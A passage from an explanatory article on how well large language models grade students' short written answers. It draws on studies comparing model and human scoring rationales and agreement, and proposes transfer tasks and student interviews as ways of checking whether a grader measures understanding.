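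The study is limited because a model may not score by the rules it writes when asked, and this is true of newer models too. The reasons a model gives for individual scores may also differ from how it chose them. *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (Hua, Jiao and Song, 2025) compared such reasons for 30 emails by American college students learning Chinese. Seven models, from GPT-3.5 to OpenAI's o1, and an experienced human rater scored each email from 0 to 6 and explained their scores.

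GPT-4o's scores agreed with the rater's almost as well as a second human's did (QWK of 0.86 versus 0.87). But when GPT-4o and the rater gave the same score, the cosine similarity between their explanations averaged only 0.45. Across the seven models, this average ranged from 0.43 to 0.60. The model with the highest average, o1, agreed with the rater's scores much less well (QWK of 0.66).

In Hua and colleagues' figures, six of the seven models gave explanations slightly closer to the rater's when the scores were one point apart than when they matched, although the paper concludes the opposite. The differences are mostly small, and for Gemini 2.0 only one email had a one-point gap. Embeddings also handle reversals of meaning badly, so "fully answers the question" and "doesn't fully answer the question" could look very similar. And because the second human's explanations weren't available,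 we don't know how similar two people's reasons would have been. The safest conclusion is that matching scores didn't indicate more similar explanations.

### Easy for people, hard for models

In a 2026 meta-analysis, Hardy tested whether LLMs grade a question well when human markers agree on it almost perfectly. The analysis covered 890 results from eight studies, all using the same ten short-answer questions from American schools. For each question, Hardy compared how well models agreed with humans and how well humans agreed with each other.

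Agreement between humans didn't predict agreement between models and humans. The estimated relationship was zero, with a 95% interval from −0.27 to 0.28, but with only ten questions, a moderate relationship in either direction is still possible. Models agreed less with humans on reading questions than on science questions. Hardy advises readers to rely on the direction of the estimates, not their size. The studies used older models, from BERT to GPT-4.1 mini, and some trained the models on human scores, so the results don't directly describe current LLM graders.

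The question on which human markers agreed most, with a QWK of 0.968, was the hardest for the models. The best model reached 0.734, and GPT-4 reached 0.495. Students read a story and had to name one trait of a character called Rose, supported by a detail from the text. A trait is a lasting quality, but some students wrote that Rose was "frustrated," which is a passing emotion, or "caring for her sister," which is an action. Human markers rejected these answers, but in Hardy's own trials, models often accepted them, even when the prompt included more detailed instructions and the whole story.

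A grader that mistakes emotions for traits can be quite consistent, since it can accept every answer that names an emotion. But the difference between a trait and an emotion is much of what the question tests. Under the scoring rules, a student who doesn't name a valid trait gets 0 even if the supporting detail is good, so a grader that accepts "frustrated" can turn a 0 into a 2.

Published results may understate such problems. Hardy found 75 studies that had tested language models on this data set, but 65 of them either didn't report QWK, the data set's standard measure, or left out some of its ten questions. Some studies left out the questions that models find hardest.

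### Testing understanding directly

Messick thought the most revealing evidence might come from studying how people arrive at their answers. The simplest way to do this is to ask students how they worked something out, or to have them think aloud as they answer. Another method is to check whether students' scores predict their performance on other tasks that need the same understanding.

For the photosynthesis question, the plant in the sealed jar is such a transfer task, because students have to apply what they know to a new situation. Suppose 100 students answer the original question and an LLM grades it. A week later they answer the jar question, and a teacher who hasn't seen the first scores marks it. Here are some invented results:

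| Score on the original question | Explained the jar correctly | Didn't |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 20 |
| 0 or 1 | 10 | 40 |

The first score carries some information about understanding, since 60% of the students who got a 2 could explain the jar, compared with 20% of the others. But it would mislead a teacher about 30 of the 100 students. The 20 with full marks who couldn't explain the jar may have memorised a sentence, and the 10 with lower scores who could explain it may have lost marks for clumsy writing. The teacher could check these explanations by talking to some students from each group.

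The same design can compare two graders. If one grader's scores better predict performance on the jar question, that is a reason to prefer it for measuring understanding, even if it agrees slightly less often with human markers. It also helps to compare the scores with students' results on an English test. If the scores follow those results more closely than performance on the jar question, the grader may be measuring fluency.

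A follow-up question within the test can serve a similar purpose, as in Frohn's items, where students explain a multiple-choice answer in a short chat. A student who has only memorised "gives off oxygen" will struggle when asked where the oxygen goes when the jar is sealed. By contrast, asking a model to infer transfer from the original answer adds little. The models in the computer science study also had to judge whether each student had shown "learning transfer," but had no separate transfer task to base this on.

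Direct tests also have problems. An LLM that takes marks off for clumsy writing will probably do the same when it grades the follow-up answers, so it's safer to have people judge them, at least partly through conversation. Transfer tasks also become less useful once the jar question appears in revision guides, because students can memorise that answer too. Longer tasks leave less time for other topics, which Messick describes as a conflict between depth and breadth, since a test that examines one topic thoroughly may reveal little about the rest of the subject.

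A school can evaluate a grader by interviewing only some of its students. Messick suggests asking students about their methods during trials of a test, before its scores count. A few dozen conversations could show whether full marks usually go with understanding, provided they include students with low scores and students who write awkwardly.
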